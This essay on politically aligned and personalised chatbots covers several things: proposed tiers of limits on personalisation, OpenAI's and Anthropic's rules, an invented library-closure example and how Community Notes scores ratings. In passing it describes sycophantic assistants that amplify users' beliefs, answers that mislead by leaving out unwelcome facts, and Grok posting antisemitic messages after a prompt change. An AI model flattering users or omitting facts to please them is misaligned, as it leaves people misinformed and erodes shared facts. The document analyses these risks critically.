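Some companies build chatbots for one political side. Vivek (2026), in *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*, describes six chatbots that handled political questions very differently, including Arya, from the right-wing social network Gab. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested two openly political chatbots and five mainstream ones, and found that new models on conservative social networks are dividing the market, though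 they perform unevenly.

Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist and one of the researchers behind the 2025 survey, told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that such separate models would lower the stakes because no single company would seem to dictate values to everyone. But he also asked whether it is good for people to have an AI that only tells them what they already believe.

It isn't clear how many people want a model that shares their politics. In the 2025 survey of 10,007 people, respondents were on average more interested in using a model after the researchers had told it to be more neutral. But *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* cites research in which people preferred chatbots that shared their political views, even though these left them less informed. Both findings could be right if people tend to see their own side's account as the neutral one. Liberals who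 picked the bot that reads The Guardian and conservatives who picked the one that reads Fox News may all have thought they were choosing the more reliable sources.

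## Proposals for limits on how far an assistant adapts to its user

Pooled feedback would keep rival assistants similar only if their makers cooperated, but a company can act alone to limit how far its own assistant adapts to each user. Several researchers have proposed rules for this, and they mostly agree that tone can vary between users but facts should not. The proposals are much less clear about choices that fall between tone and fact, such as which facts to put first and which to leave out, and many political answers depend on these choices.

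### Three tiers of limits

Developers usually align a language model by asking people to rate its answers and then training it on the ratings. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment of Large Language Models* that typically fewer than 100 people supply these ratings, while hundreds of millions use the models. The paper considers adapting the model to each user instead.

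An ordinary language model gives every possible next word a probability that depends on the words before it. In personalised alignment, the probability also depends on the user, Uᵢ:

p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, Uᵢ).

An assistant that adapts to its user can give two people different answers to the same question. Kirk and colleagues compare this adaptation to tailoring a suit, whereas someone who picks Grok over Claude is choosing a ready-made product.

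The benefits and risks of personalisation often have the same source. A model that predicts what its user needs saves her time, but she may come to depend on it. If it respects her values, it may also confirm her biases. Society could gain because personalised models would serve people whose dialects current models handle badly, and no company would impose one set of values on everyone. But people could also drift into echo chambers, and some might be unable to afford the technology. Kirk and colleagues argue that the individual harms add up, so a model that misinforms one person by reinforcing her mistakes polarises society when it does the same to millions. They don't estimate how likely or serious any of these effects are.

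They propose three tiers of limits, and a lower tier cannot override a higher one.

| Who decides | What the tier covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers | Content that is illegal whatever the user wants | Incitement to genocide, child abuse material |
| Companies and developer communities | Legal content that is risky or disputed | "Anti-woke" jokes, a far-left or far-right model |
| Users | Everything else | Reading level, style, what the model remembers |

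The three-tier approach works well for dangerous content but less well for preserving common ground. No law stops an assistant from leaving a council's deficit out of its account of library closures, so the decision falls to the company, which gains by pleasing the user. Kirk and colleagues also expect companies to set different limits, which would give people another reason to sort themselves by politics. All three tiers restrict what a model can produce, but none requires it to give every user any particular information.

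### The companies' own rules

OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) contains an earlier, simpler version of the idea. OpenAI wanted each user to be able to customise its AI "up to limits defined by society", even if the company strongly disagreed with the results. It also warned that extreme customisation could produce "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". Later tests of assistants with memory partly confirmed this. OpenAI thought setting all the limits itself would concentrate too much power, so it promised to involve the public.

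OpenAI now sets its limits in the Model Spec, which its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a "formal framework for model behavior". When it released the February 2025 version, OpenAI said that users and developers could "fully customize model behavior within boundaries set by platform-level rules". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "Assume an objective point of view" as a user-level rule in that version, so objectivity was a default that users could change. The ban on helping with targeted political manipulation was not a user-level rule.

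OpenAI revised the document in August and October 2026. The August update clarifies how a model should handle "false or unsupported premises", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). This matters if the nurse asks why the council closed all ten libraries, although it closed only three. The October version has five central values, including "faithfulness to human intent" and "honesty and transparency", and adds guidance on memory and personalisation, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The two quoted values can conflict. If the nurse asks for the case against the closures, giving her only that case would be faithful to her intent, but the model might also need to mention the deficit to be honest.

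Anthropic takes a similar position in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. By default, Claude should give balanced information on political questions and not volunteer its own opinions on divisive ones, but it should state well-established facts plainly, even when unwelcome. Businesses that build products on Claude can change some of these defaults.

Since May 2025, xAI has published Grok's system prompts, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. In July 2025, one of them included an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. xAI deleted the line within days, after Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. A company can therefore change the limits for all its users at once, and most of them will never read either version.

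OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about how the company's models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed it in response to some of the disagreements. This is more consultation than most companies have attempted, but OpenAI wrote the rules first and decided which objections to accept. In another statement, OpenAI says its own usage policies set the "broad, common-sense boundaries" of personalisation, which falls short of letting society define the limits.

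### The case for more adaptation

An assistant that treats all users alike still needs some standard for a good answer. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that in practice this standard is the preferences of an average user who may not exist. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% want caveats, training on the combined ratings produces a direct model. A user who wants caveats and also has unusual tastes in formality and detail gets a model that suits her on none of the three. The raters are mostly educated, Western and English-speaking, so the same people tend to lose out repeatedly.

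Gârbacea describes personalisation as a Pareto improvement, a change that makes some people better off and nobody worse off. This is plausible when an assistant adjusts the length of its answers, but less plausible when it filters news, because if one person never sees a story, her neighbours may not be able to discuss it with her.

Gârbacea accepts that "shared reality and common knowledge may erode" if everyone uses a different system. But she thinks averaging also has a drawback, and cites a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. She proposes "bounded personalization", in which accuracy and safety would be the same for everyone, while style, tone and emphasis could vary. Adapting to the user on value-laden topics would require safeguards such as transparency and user control. The system would satisfy users'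 preferences as far as it could while still showing them a range of viewpoints. Gârbacea adds that many people don't want to live in a filter bubble, and that an assistant can learn this preference like any other.

Requiring assistants to show a range of viewpoints would protect each person from a narrow set of opinions, but it would not ensure that people read about the same subjects. A nurse could read five opinions about hospital pay while her neighbour reads five about parking, leaving both well informed but with no story in common.

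Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models … Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere*, make a moral case for filters that are accountable to the user. Platforms infer what people want from what they click, so they must monitor people constantly, and the largest platforms learn the most. Clicks are also a poor guide to a person's considered preferences, meaning what she would choose with better information, more options and more self-control. Relying on them therefore weakens her ability to direct her own attention for reasons she accepts.

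A language model can filter a user's feed by reading the posts and asking her what she wants, so it doesn't need data on millions of other people. She can ask why it showed her something, then correct its description of her interests. *Frontier AI Ethics* (Lazar, 2024) calls such systems "Attention Guardians". Lazar thought the big platforms would keep them out, but that they could transform social media built on open protocols.

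Lazar and colleagues think the fear of filter bubbles is "likely to remain exaggerated", because people can already shut out other views and most don't. Agents can also follow an instruction to seek diversity, and regulators could forbid the worst designs. The Facebook data support the first point, since most users' feeds were far from closed. But a platform chose most of what those users read. This gave them some things in common that they hadn't asked for, which people can lose even if they don't want a bubble.

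They come closer to the problem when they discuss a different objection, that personal agents could turn social media into a "ghost town" where software reads the posts and people no longer see one another's tastes. They call this a design question and don't think it is intractable. Yet they criticise chronological feeds for doing little to help allocate collective attention, and an agent that serves one person has no obvious advantage there, since someone would have to tell it what everyone else was paying attention to.

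### Combining a person's data

If a filter should answer to its user, she may want it to know more about her than any platform does. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries*, argue that only the user can combine the information about her. Amazon has her purchases and YouTube has her viewing history, but the companies have little reason to share this data with each other, and neither knows that she has just changed jobs. European law entitles her to download her data, and an AI agent can now interpret the files.

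Fifteen people tried this with their own data. In one test, the agent ranked a list that mixed products a person was about to buy with 40 decoys. With Amazon data alone, its top five included at least one real purchase 86.6% of the time. With Google data as well, the figure was 90.0%. In another test, people judged YouTube videos without knowing which data the agent had used.

| Videos people said they would want to watch | YouTube data only | Data from several platforms |
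|---|---|---|
| Close to what they already watched | 61.5% | 64.6% |
| Outside their YouTube habits | 45.3% | 58.3% |

More data helped most with the unfamiliar videos, which is mildly encouraging for anyone worried that a detailed profile will narrow what a person sees. But "unfamiliar" meant new to the user's YouTube history, so a video about marathons could count even if the user had been shopping for running shoes on Amazon. The agent was finding interests the user had shown elsewhere, and Wang and colleagues did not measure whether different people's recommendations overlapped.

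They acknowledge that the company running the agent could end up knowing more about the user than any platform ever had. In the long term, they propose running the model on her own device. This would protect her privacy but weaken the middle tier of Kirk's scheme. A company can change the rules of a model it hosts, but it has much less control over one that someone has downloaded and altered. The limits on that model would mostly be those set by law and by its owner.

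### A baseline for everyone

Marchal and colleagues treat "a common baseline of verifiable, evidence-based knowledge" as a public good, something everyone benefits from whether or not they help maintain it. People tend to neglect public goods, and a user who asks for a more agreeable briefing has little reason to think about this one. Marchal and colleagues also worry about the opposite danger, that assistants trained on similar data will make everyone frame problems the same way. A common baseline should therefore leave room for different interpretations.

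Marchal and colleagues' hardest example is a user who wants to explore the theory that the Earth is flat. An assistant that follows her wishes might give her a long, sympathetic account that makes the theory seem more credible than it is. One that keeps interrupting with corrections may strike her as pedantic. The researchers suggest a small set of rules that no user can change, such as refusing to incite violence or to create an immediate risk to public health. Beyond those rules, the assistant would by default add the context that society has an interest in, but the user would keep control.

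This leaves very little fixed, and excludes facts such as the shape of the Earth and the council's budget. Most shared knowledge would depend on a default that users can turn off, as objectivity did in the 2025 Model Spec. That may be the right choice in a free society, and most people keep the defaults. But a default protects common ground least among people who want to leave it, since they can turn it off.

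Marchal and colleagues also propose "knowledge sanctuaries", collections of scientific, historical and cultural material checked by people and run by libraries and universities. Assistants with different personalities could then refer to the same sources. They admit that cultures differ over what counts as evidence and who counts as an authority, so choosing the material would be contentious.

### Three ways to answer one question

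Suppose the nurse, who opposes the library closures, and her neighbour, who supports them, each ask an assistant, "Did the council have to close the libraries?" In this invented case, the closures save £600,000 a year, which covers 5% of the council's £12 million shortfall. Library visits have fallen by 30% in ten years, but visits by children have risen by 10%.

| Design | The nurse's answer | Her neighbour's answer |
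|---|---|---|
| Same answer for all | All the figures, then the arguments on each side | Identical |
| Same facts, user's emphasis | All the figures, starting with children's visits | All the figures, starting with the £12 million gap |
| Fully adapted | "No. The saving covers only 5% of the gap, and children's visits were rising." | "Yes. The council was £12 million short, and visits had fallen by 30%." |

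Both fully adapted answers give only correct figures, but the two people would come away with different accounts of what happened because of what the answers leave out. To prevent this, a rule that facts must be the same for everyone has to cover omissions as well as errors.

The middle design fixes this by including every figure in both answers. It would fit Gârbacea's rule that emphasis can vary, and it is probably the best compromise for a patient reader. But if the nurse stops after the first sentence, she learns about the children and not the deficit, so for her the middle design works like the fully adapted one. A developer could check how often this happens by giving both users the same short quiz afterwards. If they gave the same figures, the difference in emphasis would have done little to reduce their agreement on facts.

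It is also unclear what counts as the same fact. The saving can be reported as £600,000, 5% of the gap, or 75p per resident in a city of 800,000. All three are correct, but they don't sound equally important. Suppose the council moved the collections of two of the three libraries into local schools. One assistant could report three closures, while another could report one closure and two moves. Neither would have invented anything, because the difference depends on whether a collection moved to a school still counts as a library.

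Giving everyone the same answer prevents users from getting different versions, but somebody still has to choose the order, units and wording. If those choices are slanted, every user gets the same slant. However, people can argue about the same text, and a critic who spots the slant can show it to everyone else.

### Community Notes

X already has a way to choose shared facts without relying on company editors. Volunteers write short corrections to posts, called Community Notes, and other volunteers rate them. X shows qualifying notes to people who see the post, whatever their politics. Lazar and colleagues mention Community Notes as an example of bridging, the quality that Hogg and colleagues wanted to measure in middleware services.

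A simple vote would let the larger camp decide. X instead fits a model to all the ratings, in which 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, iᵤ is how generous the rater usually is, and iₙ is how helpful the note is after accounting for the other terms. The last term, for viewpoint, is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The model infers each viewpoint from the pattern of ratings, without labels for who is liberal or conservative, because people who agree about some notes tend to agree about others.

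In the basic version of the system, a note needs an iₙ of about 0.4 to appear. Suppose μ is 0.3, raters are neither generous nor harsh, and each has a viewpoint of +1 or −1. Two notes each get 100 ratings, 90 of them from +1 raters.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the +1 camp | 90 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Helpful ratings from the −1 camp | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| All helpful ratings | 90% | 89% |
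| Viewpoint of the note, fₙ | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Helpfulness of the note, iₙ | 0.20 | 0.55 |

Note A is slightly more popular, but the model attributes much of its support to viewpoint, so only Note B appears. (The real calculation also shrinks these numbers somewhat, and shrinks iₙ more than the viewpoint terms. This makes it hard for a note to qualify if only one camp has rated it.)

The method measures agreement rather than accuracy, so a note that makes a true statement will probably never appear if one camp rejects it. Waiting for agreement also takes time. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, found that posts got about 46% fewer reposts after a note appeared than they would have without one, but only about 12% fewer over their whole life. This suggests that roughly three quarters of the reposting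 had happened before the note arrived.

Coverage is limited too. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that has often criticised X, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election for which volunteers had written accurate notes. In 74% of cases, X was not showing the notes to all users. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that more than 90% of all proposed notes never appear. Many proposed notes are poor or unnecessary, but the election posts suggest that good ones also go unpublished. X began letting AI programs draft notes in 2025. This could produce drafts sooner, but people in both camps still have to rate the notes before they appear.

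A personal filter could easily remove this shared layer. An assistant that summarises X for the nurse might leave out the note on her neighbour's post, or soften it because she agrees with him. A rule that assistants must pass on such notes unchanged would be fairly simple to write and test, and assistants could still adapt everything else.

Community Notes depends on many people seeing the same post, so it would not help with answers that an assistant writes itself. A briefing written for the nurse has only one reader, and nobody else can correct it. The volunteers could attach notes to claims instead of posts, so that every assistant that repeated the council's savings figure would show the same correction. But software would have to detect when two differently worded sentences make the same claim, and it would be hard to tell whether "three closures" and "one closure and two moves" do.
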